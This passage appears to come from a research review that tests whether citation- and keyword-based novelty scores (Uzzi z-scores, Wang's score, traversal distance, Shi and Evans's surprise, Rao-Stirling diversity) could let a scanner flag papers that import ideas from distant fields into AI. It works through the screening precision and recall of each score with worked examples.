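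In the invented example, suppose that B–D is the only pair without a precedent and, for simplicity, that the lists cover just A, C and a second physics journal, E. Earlier papers paired B with these three journals 30,000, 3,000 and 0 times, and D with them 240, 300 and 4,000 times. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 8.1 million. Dividing this by the product of the two lists' lengths (the square roots of their summed squares, about 30,150 and 4,018) gives a cosine of 0.067. The paper's score is 1 − 0.067, or 0.93. If B and D had been two machine-learning journals with a cosine of 0.9, the paper would have scored 0.1.

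Ordinary pairs don't change this total, so a single physics reference in a long list still counts. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2018), in *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References*, report that only 11 percent of the papers Wang and colleagues studied made a first-time pair, and that 54 percent of those made exactly one. A scanner would therefore have a much shorter reading list than with Uzzi and colleagues' cutoff.

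The score as Bornmann and colleagues describe it cannot be computed on publication day, because a new pair of journals counts only if at least one other paper cites both within the next three years. The rule presumably exists to exclude pairs created by stray citations that have nothing to do with the paper's argument. Under this rule, the invented paper scores 0.93 if another paper repeats the B–D pair and zero if none does, although its text and references are the same in both cases. Ke and colleagues' observation that a paper's novelty is fixed when it is written therefore doesn't hold for this score.

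The delay might be tolerable for slow transfers. The three-year window for a 2015 paper on diffusion models closed at the end of 2018, before anyone had used the method to make convincing images. But the window for a late-2024 paper on Muon would close at the end of 2027, more than two years after the release of Kimi K2. A pair can qualify earlier if another paper repeats it, but detection then depends on other researchers noticing the idea first.

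The rule also complicates any claim that the score predicts influence. Papers whose combinations nobody took up lose their points before the test begins, so the papers that still score high have already had some success. A scanner could drop the rule and score every first-time pair immediately, but its list would include more accidental pairs, and evidence about the original score would not automatically apply to the new one.

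The methods of Uzzi and colleagues and of Lee, Walsh and Wang require a shorter wait. Both compare a paper with everything published in the same year, so a paper published in January has no exact score until the database includes the rest of that year's papers. Using the previous year's counts would avoid most of this delay.

### New phrases and distances between concepts

Journals are crude stand-ins for ideas, because one physics journal may publish work on magnets, lasers and galaxies. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025) instead score a paper by counting the words and phrases in its text that are new to the literature, and the pairs of words or phrases that appear together for the first time. Xiang, Welke and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Distance*, describe these counts as recent high-performing measures.

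A text score can detect a borrowed idea even if the paper cites nothing from the field the idea came from. However, the same phrase can mean different things in different fields. Zhao and Zhang give the example of "neural network", which usually means a program in computer science and a web of living cells in biology. The same idea can also have different names, so a program that compares phrases would have no basis for connecting Jarzynski's equation with annealed importance sampling.

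Some researchers have tried to extract more meaningful units than phrases. Zhao and Zhang describe a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, which calculated the share of unusual pairs among the methods, datasets, tools and metrics named in the full texts of natural language processing papers. Pairs that included a method contributed most to the novelty scores. This approach is closer to what an AI scanner needs than a count of journals, since an imported technique is usually a method.

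All of these scores are based on pairs of items. Xiang and colleagues argue that this misses how a paper's ideas fit together as a whole. They propose cognitive traversal distance, the length of the shortest route that visits every concept in the paper. Calculating it is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities.

Xiang and colleagues illustrate their measure with two imaginary papers, each joining four concepts, A to D. In the first, A is 1 unit from B, B is 3 from C and C is 1 from D, while the remaining distances are 4, 4 and 5. The shortest route through all four concepts is A–B–C–D, with a length of 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. In the second paper, every concept is 3 units from every other, so the shortest route has a length of 9. The average distance between concepts is 3 in both papers, so a score based on the average would rate them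 equally. A score based on the largest distance would rank the first paper higher, because A and D are 5 units apart. Xiang and colleagues rank the second higher, because in the first paper B and C connect A to D in shorter steps.

That ranking is reasonable if novelty means the effort of integrating many ideas. It is less clearly right for a scanner, who may be looking for the kind of long link that A and D represent. The traversal distance also grows with the number of concepts. If every distance between concepts is 0.5, a paper with ten concepts has a traversal distance of 4.5 and one with twenty has 9.5. When Xiang and colleagues divided by the number of concepts, most versions of the measure explained somewhat less, though they still did better than averages.

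For real papers, they used Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the US National Library of Medicine's vocabulary for indexing biomedical research. Papers have about ten of these terms on average. The distance between two terms depends on how they appeared in the previous five years of literature. In one version, each term has a list of how often it occurred with every other term, and the distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, much as in the Wang score. A pair that includes a new term gets the maximum distance of 1.

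The vocabulary also introduces some hindsight, because the library applies new terms to old papers, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers Using the Latent Distances between Knowledge Units*. For example, a 2012 paper now carries the term "Heme-Binding Proteins", which the library introduced in 2020. A researcher who scores old papers today may therefore credit them with concepts that had no official name at the time. A scanner working in the present would not have these later terms.

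### Do experts agree with the scores?

Bornmann and colleagues ran the first large test of whether these scores measure novelty. They used F1000Prime, a service on which experts recommended biomedical papers and attached tags to explain why. Four of the tags suggest novelty: "new finding", "hypothesis", "novel drug target" and "technical advance". Others, such as "confirmation", suggest the opposite. If a novelty score works, papers with higher scores should have more tags of the first kind and fewer of the second.

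Lee, Walsh and Wang's version of the Uzzi score passed the test against tags. Among the 23,206 papers from 2013 to 2015, an increase of one standard deviation in the score went with 7.47 percent more "new finding" tags, 28.78 percent more tags for technical advances, 58.78 percent more for drug targets and 13.45 percent fewer for confirmations.

These percentages describe small effects. The average paper had 0.85 "new finding" tags, so a 7.47 percent increase raises that to about 0.91. Bornmann and colleagues also report a pseudo-R², a rough guide to how much of the variation a model explains. It was 0.33 percent for new findings and below 3 percent for every tag. The score is related to what experts regard as novel, but too weakly to predict the tags on a particular paper.

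In the same study, the score was much better at separating expert-recommended papers from a random sample of other papers. For 2015, an increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of being in F1000Prime by almost eight. I suspect that journals explain a good part of this. The comparison papers came from the same subject categories and years but not from the same journals, and F1000Prime's experts paid particular attention to leading journals. Tahamtan and Bornmann cite a finding by Boyack and Klavans that three general journals, *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, accounted for 9.4 percent of all atypical combinations. A paper could therefore get a high score partly by citing prestigious general journals.

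The Wang score mostly failed to match the novelty tags. A one standard deviation increase in the score was associated with 3.91 percent fewer "new finding" tags, 4.10 percent fewer tags for drug targets, and almost no change in tags for technical advances. Of the four novelty tags, only "hypothesis" became more common as the score rose, by 1.6 percent. A simple keyword score, the share of a paper's keywords that were new to its subject, did no better.

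However, Bornmann and colleagues list Wang scores as low as −152.86 in this test, but the formula cannot produce a negative number because a cosine cannot be greater than 1. Wang helped with the calculation, so perhaps the program differed from the printed formula. Without an explanation, their result is a reason to be cautious about the Wang score but not a good reason to discard it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the original *z*-score in 2026, using papers from the journal *PLoS ONE* and tags from the same service under its new name, H1 Connect. They matched each tagged paper with an untagged one from the same issue and discipline with the same number of authors. As expected, the *z*-score rated papers tagged for hypotheses, drug targets and technical advances as less conventional than their matches, although the difference for technical advances was not statistically significant. Papers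 tagged for new findings were unexpectedly rated slightly more conventional than their matches. This reversal was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, so it may be chance.

Their own measure combines three kinds of distance between MeSH terms: how often the terms occur together in papers, how a language model represents their meanings, and where they sit in the MeSH hierarchy. A paper's score is the share of its term pairs that rank among the most distant tenth. The measure did better than the *z*-score, with significant results in the right direction for three of the four tags. But the differences were small, with papers that had any novelty tag averaging 0.138 and their matched papers 0.135.

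Even those results are probably too favourable. Zhao and colleagues repeated the matching five times and pooled the results, so 874 tagged papers became 4,370 observations, which makes the findings look more certain than they are. They also concede that they scored papers from 2007 to 2015 using data on how terms occur together in papers up to 2019. Some links that were unusual in 2008 may have looked ordinary by 2019.

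One of their examples raises more basic doubts. A radiology paper received a high score partly because it combined "Humans" with "Image Processing, Computer-Assisted", two terms that occur together only twice in their data and belong to different branches of the vocabulary. A radiologist is unlikely to find that combination surprising.

Other tests suggest that the scores may measure something other than novelty. According to Zhao and Zhang, Fontana and colleagues found in 2020 that the Uzzi score overlaps with interdisciplinarity, the degree to which a paper draws on several disciplines, and that the Wang score captures only structural features of citation networks. The first criticism should matter little to someone scanning for ideas from distant fields, since they are partly looking for interdisciplinary papers.

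A survey by Shibayama and colleagues is more troubling. They measured the distance between the titles of a paper's references and asked scientists to rate the novelty of their own papers. Zhao and Zhang report that this distance correlated significantly with the ratings for new theories, phenomena and materials, but not for new methods. The result for methods matters here because most of the transfers into AI described earlier, including diffusion and temporal-difference learning, were methods.

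### Different winners on different tests

Xiang and colleagues compared scores on two sets of biomedical papers that experts had singled out. The first contained F1000Prime papers with novelty tags, each matched with one that had none. The second contained papers that had won their authors a Nobel Prize, matched with others from the same journal, year and subfield. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a statistical model using the score will rank a randomly chosen novel paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50 percent.

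The traversal distance beat simpler ways of combining the same distances. On 8,902 pairs of F1000Prime papers, it reached an AUC of about 61 percent, compared with 52 percent for both the average distance and the 90th percentile. On 172 pairs of Nobel papers, it reached up to 59 percent, while the simpler scores did no better than guessing.

In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 papers that join AI to a distant field will lead to a dangerous capability. A generous assumption is that the score picks out those ten as well as it picks out papers with novelty tags, at 61 percent. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width, the averages are then about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Flagging the 500 highest-scoring papers would catch about one of the ten on average, about twice as many as choosing 500 at random.

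Xiang and colleagues then compared the traversal distance with Arts, Melluso and Veugelers's text scores on slightly fewer papers. The table gives the AUCs in percent, using the best version of the traversal distance for each set.

| Score | F1000Prime papers | Nobel papers |
|---|---|---|
| Traversal distance | 65.3 | 61.1 |
| New words | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| New phrases | 64.1 | 59.6 |
| New word pairs | 63.8 | 65.7 |
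| New phrase pairs | 63.8 | 66.5 |

Scores based on new word pairs and phrase pairs performed best for Nobel papers and worst for F1000Prime papers, where they had no significant relationship with the tags. Counts of single new words and phrases were significant for F1000Prime papers but not for Nobel papers.

All of these models also controlled for factors such as text length, which is why even a useless score could come with an AUC of 63.8 percent. On the F1000Prime papers, the traversal distance therefore added only about 1.5 points. Phrase pairs had a larger advantage on the Nobel papers, and it held up when Xiang and colleagues repeated the matching ten times, but it is based on only 142 prizewinning papers.

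Xiang and colleagues think that Nobel papers often introduce new concepts or terms, which a stable vocabulary such as MeSH is slow to include. That may be part of the reason, but if it were the full explanation, scores based on single new phrases should also have done well on the Nobel papers. Perhaps prizewinning work stands out more for connecting ideas in new ways than for new terms, and the text scores detect connections that MeSH is too coarse to show.

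A scanner who tuned a program on one of these sets could easily choose the wrong score for the other. Neither set closely resembles the real target, since both consist of biomedical papers and neither has anything to do with danger. Nobel papers are arguably the better guide to rare breakthroughs, but a committee chose them with decades of hindsight. AI papers also lack MeSH terms. Zhao and colleagues suggest their method could work with other classifications, such as the Computer Science Ontology, but they haven't tested it outside biomedicine.

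### Where researchers say their ideas came from

Scores that use references also depend on the assumption that a paper's reference list reflects the ideas that went into it. Tahamtan and Bornmann tested this on eight landmark papers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science. They emailed an author of each paper to ask where the idea had come from and whether the cited works reflected it.

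Most of the authors traced their ideas to practical problems, conversations or their own earlier work. Jorge Hirsch, a physicist, invented the *h*-index while evaluating job applicants in his department. A scientist has an index of *h* if *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Hirsch was unfamiliar with the literature on bibliometrics, and the works he cited played little part in the idea. Francis Narin needed to compare medical research institutes fairly, even though papers on dentistry get far fewer citations than papers on biochemistry, so he decided to count how many of an institute's papers were among the most cited tenth in their field. András Schubert developed another indicator partly through discussions with a chemist, and the first English paper on it had no references because the conference allowed so little space.

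Michel Zitt and Henk Moed were exceptions. Zitt said earlier publications had been important to his work on adjusting citation counts for differences between fields, and he had cited the main ones. Moed also built on previous research, much of which he cited. Tahamtan and Bornmann picked the eight papers from their own knowledge of the field and say the results cannot be generalised.

Studies of inventors give some support from a larger group. Tahamtan and Bornmann describe a survey in which Japanese inventors said that the scientific literature cited in their patents had been essential to only 18 percent of the inventions. In interviews, 33 Belgian inventors said that scientific work had inspired about half of the inventions, but 30 percent of the patents for those science-inspired inventions cited no science.

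A novelty score can work even when a paper's references aren't the source of its idea. If a physicist explains a method to an AI researcher over lunch, and the researcher later cites a physics textbook to help readers follow the argument, the unusual pair still appears in the reference list. How well the score works depends on how often papers don't cite the distant field at all, as the 1986 paper on backpropagation didn't cite control theory.

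It was largely missing from one of Tahamtan and Bornmann's cases too. Henry Small, who introduced co-citation analysis in 1973, told them that the idea grew out of his earlier work on the history of nuclear physics, in which he paired authors, subject headings and references to work out who had mattered in the 1920s and 1930s. But his paper mostly cites information science. Small included its two physics references only to explain the history of some topics, so a program that relied on the reference list might have credited the idea to the wrong field.

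## Do papers with unusual combinations have more impact?

Novelty scores agree only weakly with expert opinion, but they could still help a scanner if papers with high scores later had more impact. Researchers have mostly tested this by counting citations, and most start from a result Uzzi and colleagues obtained from 17.9 million papers.

### Conventional references with a few unusual pairs

Uzzi and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was in the top 5 percent by citations eight years after publication. They classed a paper as more conventional if its median *z*-score was in the upper half for all papers, and as novel if its 10th-percentile *z*-score was below zero.

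The table gives their results for papers from 1990 to 2000. The last column shows how many hits each group would supply in a sample of 10,000 papers.

| Type of paper | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers | Hits in a sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More conventional, novel | 6.7% | 9.11 | 61 |
| More conventional, not novel | 44% | 5.82 | 256 |
| Less conventional, novel | 26% | 5.33 | 139 |
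| Less conventional, not novel | 23% | 2.05 | 47 |

The last column adds up to 503, close to the 500 hits that a 5 percent cutoff should produce, so the shares and hit rates are consistent. However, the two novel groups make up 32.7 percent of papers in the table, while the article's text gives the share of novel papers in the 1990s as 40.7 percent. If the missing 8 percent belonged in the novel groups and had the same hit rates, the overall rate would be about 5.3 percent, so the table's shares look safer for this calculation.

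Papers that are both conventional and novel, which Ke and colleagues call atypical, have nearly twice the average hit rate. Uzzi and colleagues conclude that the best science balances the two qualities, but their numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that each quality adds a fixed amount and having both brings no extra benefit. Novelty goes with 3.29 more hits per 100 among the more conventional papers and 3.28 more among the less conventional ones. Conventionality seems to add slightly more than novelty, about 3.8 hits per 100.

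In their supplement, Uzzi and colleagues report that atypical papers did best in every decade from 1950 to 2000, and also when they set the cutoff for a hit at the top 1 or 10 percent. They found similar results after controlling for the number of references and for differences between fields. The association also held when they judged novelty by the 1st or 5th percentile of a paper's *z*-scores. The 5th percentile result helps with scanning, because that measure can pick up a lone distant reference that the 10th would miss.

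### The result as a screening test

Suppose a scanner flags every atypical paper and no others. Out of 10,000 papers, it would flag 670, including 61 of the 503 hits, for a precision of about 9 percent and a recall of about 12 percent. Choosing 670 papers at random would find about 34 hits, so the scanner is better than chance, but it produces 609 false alarms and misses 442 hits.

Flagging all the novel papers, conventional or not, would raise recall to 40 percent. But the scanner would have to read almost a third of the literature, and precision would fall to 6.1 percent, just above the 5 percent base rate. About half of all hits come from papers that are conventional and not novel, because there are so many of them. No setting of this screen can find those hits without flagging most scientific papers.

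The workload would also be heavy. Uzzi and colleagues report that their database gains more than 1.4 million articles a year, and 6.7 percent of that is about 94,000. At ten minutes each, one analyst would need seven or eight years to read one year's share.

### Surprise as a failed prediction

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) reports a much stronger association. Shi and Evans built a model to predict which combinations would appear in the next year's papers. They counted a paper as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability.

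Shi and Evans describe each paper by its content (its keywords) and its context (the journals and conferences it cites). They built separate hypergraphs for content and context. In an ordinary network, each link joins two points, so an analyst has to break a paper with five keywords into ten pairs. A link in a hypergraph can join any number of points, so one link can represent all five keywords.

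The method has four steps:

1. Give every keyword a position, which is a list of probabilities that add up to one. Each probability is the keyword's degree of membership in a hidden dimension, and the dimensions turn out to resemble scientific fields.
2. Give every keyword a salience, which reflects how much researchers already use it.
3. Adjust these numbers until the combinations in real papers up to the current year come out as likely and random combinations as unlikely.
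4. Let the numbers drift a little, as they do from year to year, and calculate how many papers to expect next year for any given combination.

The expected number of papers for a combination *h* is

λₕ = (Σ_d Π_i θ_id) × Π_i *r*ᵢ

where θ_id is the membership of keyword *i* in dimension *d*, *r*ᵢ is its salience, and the products run over all the keywords in the combination. For context, journals take the place of keywords.

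As an invented example, take two dimensions, biology and computing, and three equally salient keywords. "Enzymes" and "protein folding" each have memberships of 0.9 in biology and 0.1 in computing, while "neural networks" has 0.1 in biology and 0.9 in computing. The part of the formula in brackets is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for the two biological keywords and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "enzymes" with "neural networks". The model's predicted rate for the mixed pair is therefore less than a quarter of its rate for the biological pair. The mixed pair has a higher surprise score because the score is the negative logarithm of the probability.

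A scanner could calculate this score as soon as a paper had keywords and references, because the model learns only from earlier years. Wang and colleagues' score, by contrast, needs later papers to repeat a combination. However, the bracketed part also shrinks as a list gets longer. Two biological keywords with memberships of 0.9 give 0.82, while three give 0.73. Papers with long reference lists tend to collect more citations anyway, so length could account for some of the link between surprise and impact.

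Shi and Evans applied the model to almost 20 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents, then looked at citations to those published by 2000. They defined hits as the most cited 10 percent from each year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely to be hits as a random paper, and those with the most surprising content were about twice as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were extremely surprising in both ways were hits, about five times the rate for a random paper.

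Content and context evidently measure different things, since the correlation between them was close to zero. For example, a 1997 paper on software for searching protein and DNA databases was in the 97th percentile for context, because it drew on both computing and biology, but only in the 15th for content. It became one of the 15 most-cited papers of all time. The example is encouraging for anyone looking for borrowed methods, because it shows that a tool that crosses fields can have an unusual context without unusual keywords.

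Shi and Evans also measured how far a paper's journal was from the journals where its authors had previously published. Papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Having authors with varied careers, or a team from several fields, was a weaker predictor. A scanner could use the distance measure without reading any references, by watching for physicists or psychologists who publish in AI journals for the first time.

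The evidence from patents was weaker. The most surprising patents were twice as likely as a random one to be hits, but context was less informative than it was for papers, and the distance inventors had travelled had no significant effect. Shi and Evans think this is because inventors cite distant technologies about as readily as close ones, so a distant citation carries little information. If AI researchers also come to cite distant fields routinely, their citations may become less informative for the same reason.

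Nobel Prize papers in medicine had surprising content, but their contexts were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans's explanation is that disciplinary communities tend to give prizes for advances within their own boundaries. Another possibility is that some of the most important discoveries come from deep work in one field, as Kaplan and Vakili's research suggests. Either way, a scanner who looked only for unusual contexts would have ranked many prizewinning papers low.

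### Why the two sets of figures are not comparable

Part of the gap between the hit rate of nearly 50 percent and Uzzi and colleagues' 9.11 percent comes from how the studies define a hit. A random paper has a 10 percent chance of being a hit in the first study and a 5 percent chance in Uzzi and colleagues' study. The reported rates are about 5 times and 1.8 times these base rates.

Those ratios are still not comparable, because the groups differ greatly in size. Uzzi and colleagues' best group contains 6.7 percent of all papers. Shi and Evans divided papers into a grid of 900 cells, with 30 equal bins for content and 30 for context. Since the two measures are almost uncorrelated, the most surprising cell should contain roughly one paper in 900, or 0.11 percent. Even if half of those papers are hits, they make up only about 0.5 percent of all hits. The 50 percent in Shi and Evans's statement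 that "up to 50% of outsized impact can be predicted" is the precision for this tiny group, although the wording suggests recall.

Surprising context alone may be more useful for screening. If the fourfold figure applies to the top bin of the 30, a scanner who flagged that bin would read 3.3 percent of papers, with a precision of 40 percent and a recall of 13 percent. Uzzi and colleagues' screen finds a similar share of hits but requires twice as much reading.

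But the two studies still differ in which papers they covered and how long they counted citations. Shi and Evans's main results are for biomedicine, while Uzzi and colleagues covered all of science. Shi and Evans also counted every citation up to the end of their data, which gives a paper from 1970 decades to become a hit, whereas Uzzi and colleagues stopped after eight years. A paper that became widely cited only after that could therefore be a hit in Shi and Evans's study but not in the other. To find out which score is better, someone would have to apply both to the same papers, flag the same number with each, and use one definition of a hit.

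### Does the pattern hold within disciplines?

A score can appear to predict hits just by favoring fields where papers get more citations. Suppose that biochemistry and engineering each publish 1,000 papers, of which 80 and 20 are hits. A program flags 200 biochemistry papers and 50 engineering papers, chosen at random within each field. On average, it will catch 16 hits in biochemistry and one in engineering. Its precision is then 6.8 percent, above the base rate of 5 percent, only because it flagged more papers from biochemistry.

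In *Atypical combinations are confounded by disciplinary effects*, Boyack and Klavans (2014) looked for this problem in Uzzi and colleagues' result. They used Scopus, a different database that includes conference papers, and a simpler formula that needs no shuffling. Their first results mostly agreed with the original. Atypical papers made up 9.5 percent of the sample and had a hit rate of 9.59 percent. However, novel papers with less conventional references did better than conventional papers without novelty (6.59 against 4.33 percent), the reverse of what Uzzi and colleagues found.

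Boyack and Klavans then chose the top 5 percent within each discipline instead of across all of science. Atypical papers still did best, but the gap between the best and worst groups shrank considerably. The original method had favoured fields such as biochemistry, where papers receive many citations.

They also examined the 20 journals that contributed most to the pairs. The six physics journals appeared mostly in conventional pairs. The nine journals in biochemistry and medicine tended to appear in both conventional and unusual pairs, and broad journals such as *Nature* appeared in many unusual pairs. A paper's score therefore depends partly on its discipline.

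Uzzi and colleagues had tested 243 subject categories separately, defining hits within each. Atypical papers had the highest hit rate in 64.4 percent of the categories and ranked first or second in 86.3 percent. With four groups of papers, chance alone would put atypical papers first in about a quarter of the categories. Uzzi and colleagues saw these results as support for a nearly universal pattern, whereas Boyack and Klavans saw evidence of disciplinary effects. Both readings are fair, but a scanner working in one field needs to know whether that field is among the exceptions.

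Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), in *Co-citations in context*, criticised the shuffling. Swapping citations across all of science can replace a reference on quantum physics with one on entomology. In one test, a set of applied physics papers contained one reference to genetics and heredity before shuffling and 1,496 afterwards. Real authors do not cite at random from all of science, so comparing their citations with shuffled ones makes ordinary pairs within a field look remarkably conventional.

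Bradley and colleagues shuffled citations only within sets of papers on applied physics, immunology and metabolism. This matched real citation patterns much better and changed the results. Among immunology papers, 28.6 percent of journal pairs switched from unusual to conventional or the reverse.

Among papers from 1995, conventional papers without novelty had the highest share of top 1 percent hits in immunology and metabolism, but in applied physics novel papers with less conventional references had the highest share. The leading category also varied by year. With hits defined as the top 10 percent, less conventional novel papers led in applied physics in 1995, by 12.3 to 10.9 percent, but atypical papers led in 1985 and 2005. When Bradley and colleagues analysed the whole database, atypical papers had the highest share of hits, as Uzzi and colleagues had found.

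This is serious evidence against a universal rule, although it covers only three fields. Shuffling within a field also changes what the score measures. If AI papers rarely cite physics, a shuffle within AI will produce few pairs of AI and physics journals, so the few real pairs may look ordinary. A shuffle across all of science will produce more such pairs, so the real ones will look rare. Shuffling within a field is better for judging what is unusual by that field's standards, but it could hide the distant links a scanner is looking for. Bradley and colleagues' results therefore do not show that those links are unimportant.

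Ke and colleagues repeated the original analysis in 2025 with nearly 38 million papers from a different database, Microsoft Academic Graph. Atypical papers from the 1990s again had the highest hit rate, at 7.85 percent compared with 9.11 in the original analysis. They also led in every decade from the 1950s to the 2000s, but their hit rate fell from 9.08 percent in the 1960s to 7.37 in the 2000s. Ke and colleagues suggest that links to well-established work may have become more important for getting into the top 5 percent.

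Their reproduction makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one database. It does not answer Bradley and colleagues' criticism, because Ke and colleagues also shuffled citations across all fields. They left out conference proceedings, where AI researchers publish much of their work, including the 2015 paper on diffusion models.

The association between unusual combinations and impact holds for science as a whole in three databases, with hit rates roughly one and a half to two times the average. It is weaker when hits are defined within disciplines, and the best mix of novelty and convention varies by field. None of these analyses includes a separate result for AI, so they don't show which mix would work best there.

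### Other measures and the pull of popular topics

Changing the novelty score can even reverse the association between novelty and impact. Xiang and colleagues studied 22 million biomedical papers and defined hits as the top 1 percent within each year and field, which removes some of the disciplinary problem. Higher scores on all five versions of their traversal distance were associated with a higher chance of a hit. But for two of the underlying distances, higher scores based on averages or percentiles were associated with a lower chance. More novel papers also had more variable citation counts, as Fleming had found for patents.

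The kind of novelty may matter as well. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty*, a 2026 analysis, distinguishes new theories, methods and results. Papers with new results alone had 43 percent higher odds of reaching the top 1 percent by citations than papers with all three. Papers with new methods and results had about twice the odds, although the evidence for that difference was weak.

Much of a paper's success may depend on its field. *Novelty and Foreseeing Research Trends* (2018) analyzed astronomy papers and found that the citation level of a paper's subfield explained its success better than the novelty of its subject combinations did. Boyack and Klavans found the same problem on a larger scale, across disciplines.

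*Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) measures separately how far a paper is from other work and how quickly the research around it is changing. It counts about the top 25 percent of papers as hits. Greater distance raised the chance of a hit by only 1.6 percentage points in slow-moving areas and 3.4 points in fast-moving ones. Papers in fast-moving areas were about 1.6 times as likely to be hits as those in slow-moving areas, whether they were close to other work or far from it.

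A scanner could improve a citation forecast by including how fast the surrounding field is moving, but this would favour topics that many researchers have already noticed. The first paper to bring an idea from physics into AI may not have a fast-moving field around it yet, so the forecast would be worse at flagging these early transfers, where a warning is most useful.

### From association to warning

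All of these results describe papers whose later citations the researchers could already look up. Forecasting would require fixing a cutoff in advance, scoring new papers as they appeared, and checking the hits years later. Such a forecast could go wrong if the hit rate changed. By Ke and colleagues' figures, someone relying on the 1960s rate would have expected about 9 hits per 100 atypical papers in the 2000s and got about 7.

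Novelty can help forecast citations even if it does not cause them. Papers by three or more authors are novel more often than papers by one author (49.7 against 36.1 percent), and larger teams also get more citations. But Uzzi and colleagues found an advantage for novel papers within each team size, so team size does not explain the whole association, and a scanner could not get the same benefit from counting authors. They did not rule out other explanations, such as the authors' reputation or funding.

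Peer review could also contribute to the link between surprise and impact. Shi and Evans could only study papers that had been through review, and they expect the link to depend on how sceptical reviewers are of unusual work. If reviewers reject all but the best unusual papers, those in a journal database will be better than the average unusual paper. A scanner who reads preprints, which appear before review, would also see the weaker ones, so the same score might have lower precision.

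Even a perfect citation forecast would predict only attention, which can differ from importance. In *International Research Collaboration*, Wagner, Whetsell and Mukherjee (2018) studied about 850,000 papers from 2005 and found that papers with authors from several countries had more conventional references, though they had expected these papers to be more novel. Such papers are also known to get more citations, and Wagner and colleagues suggest this is because authors in more countries reach a larger audience.

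Another possible measure of importance is disruption, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. Lin, Evans and Wu found that papers with atypical references were nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to disrupt science, though this took ten years or longer. Disruption is closer than citation counts to measuring whether a new method has replaced an old one, but it is no more related to danger than citation counts are.

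In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 papers that join AI to a distant field will lead to a dangerous capability. If Uzzi and colleagues' screen worked as well for those ten as it does for hits, which is a generous assumption, then as a rough estimate the scanner would read 670 papers and find about one of the ten, a precision of 0.18 percent. The real result would probably be worse, because all 10,000 papers already combine distant fields. Most of them would count as novel, and the score would barely distinguish them.

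## Does drawing on more distant disciplines raise impact?

Papers that combine AI with a distant field vary in how distant that field is and how heavily they draw on it, and these differences might help a scanner pick out the important ones. Researchers who study interdisciplinarity have reached conflicting results on whether papers that draw on more distant fields, or draw on them more heavily, receive more citations.

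### Variety, balance and disparity

Most of this research follows Andrew Stirling, who divided diversity into three properties. Applied to a reference list, variety is the number of disciplines cited, balance is how evenly the references are spread over them, and disparity is how different the disciplines are from each other. Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, give a formula for each. Variety is simply *n*, the number of disciplines. The other two are

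balance = −(Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) / ln *n*

disparity = (Σ *d*ᵢⱼ) / *n*(*n* − 1)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of references that go to discipline *i*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between disciplines *i* and *j*. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two disciplines' citation patterns, so it runs from 0 (identical habits) to 1 (nothing in common).

Rao-Stirling diversity, the usual composite, combines all three properties in one number:

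Rao-Stirling diversity = Σ *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ

The sum includes every pair of different disciplines, counted in both orders. The result is the average distance between the disciplines of two references picked at random from the list.

The composite can be the same for papers that combine disciplines in very different ways. For example, two hypothetical papers each have 20 references. Paper A cites 16 works on machine learning and four on statistical physics, two fields that are 0.9 apart. Paper B cites four works from each of five neighbouring disciplines, with every pair of disciplines 0.36 apart.

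| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 2 | 5 |
| Balance | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Disparity | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | 0.288 | 0.288 |

Paper A looks like a transfer from physics into AI, and paper B could be ordinary applied work, yet they have the same score. If paper A had cited only one physics work and 19 on machine learning, its score would have dropped to 0.086. The average among the 62,408 papers that Yegros-Yegros and colleagues studied was 0.367, so a scanner who ranked papers by this index would put a transfer that cites little work from its source field near the bottom.

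### Distant pairs do better

The main evidence that drawing on more distant disciplines raises impact comes from Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*. They analysed 9.2 million papers from 2000 to 2012 that cited at least two of 554 subdisciplines, and listed every pair of subdisciplines each paper cited. A paper that cited ophthalmology, astrophysics and zoology supplied three pairs, no matter how many references it had to each. For every pair, they compared the citations received by papers that cited both subdisciplines with the average for all papers from the same year that cited either one. They then sorted the pairs into ten groups of similar size by the distance between the two subdisciplines on a map of science.

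Papers behind the nearest pairs received 26 percent more citations than the benchmark, and papers behind the farthest pairs received 72 percent more. The 72 percent figure overstates the role of distance, since even papers behind the nearest pairs exceeded the benchmark. Papers behind the farthest pairs received about 37 percent more citations than those behind the nearest.

Papers that combine closely related subdisciplines probably exceed the world citation average because papers that cite many subdisciplines dominate the count. A paper that cites ten subdisciplines is counted 45 times, once for each pair, while a paper that cites two is counted once. Papers that cite many subdisciplines also tend to be cited more anyway. Those that cited only one received 34 percent fewer citations than the world average for their subdiscipline and year.

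The medians, however, rise from 1.20 times the benchmark in the nearest group to 1.48 in the seventh and then level off at about 1.50, while the means keep rising from 1.64 to 1.72. Larivière and colleagues attribute the rise in the means among the four farthest groups mainly to a few highly cited pairs. About 70 percent of pairs beat both of their benchmarks in almost every group, so more distant pairs had larger successes but hardly more frequent ones.

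Some of those successes look accidental. Papers that cited research on both child abuse and leukaemia received 27.5 times the citations expected of papers on child abuse, the highest figure for any pair. A pair needed only 30 papers to qualify, so one very highly cited paper, perhaps a worldwide survey of causes of death, could produce such a high figure.

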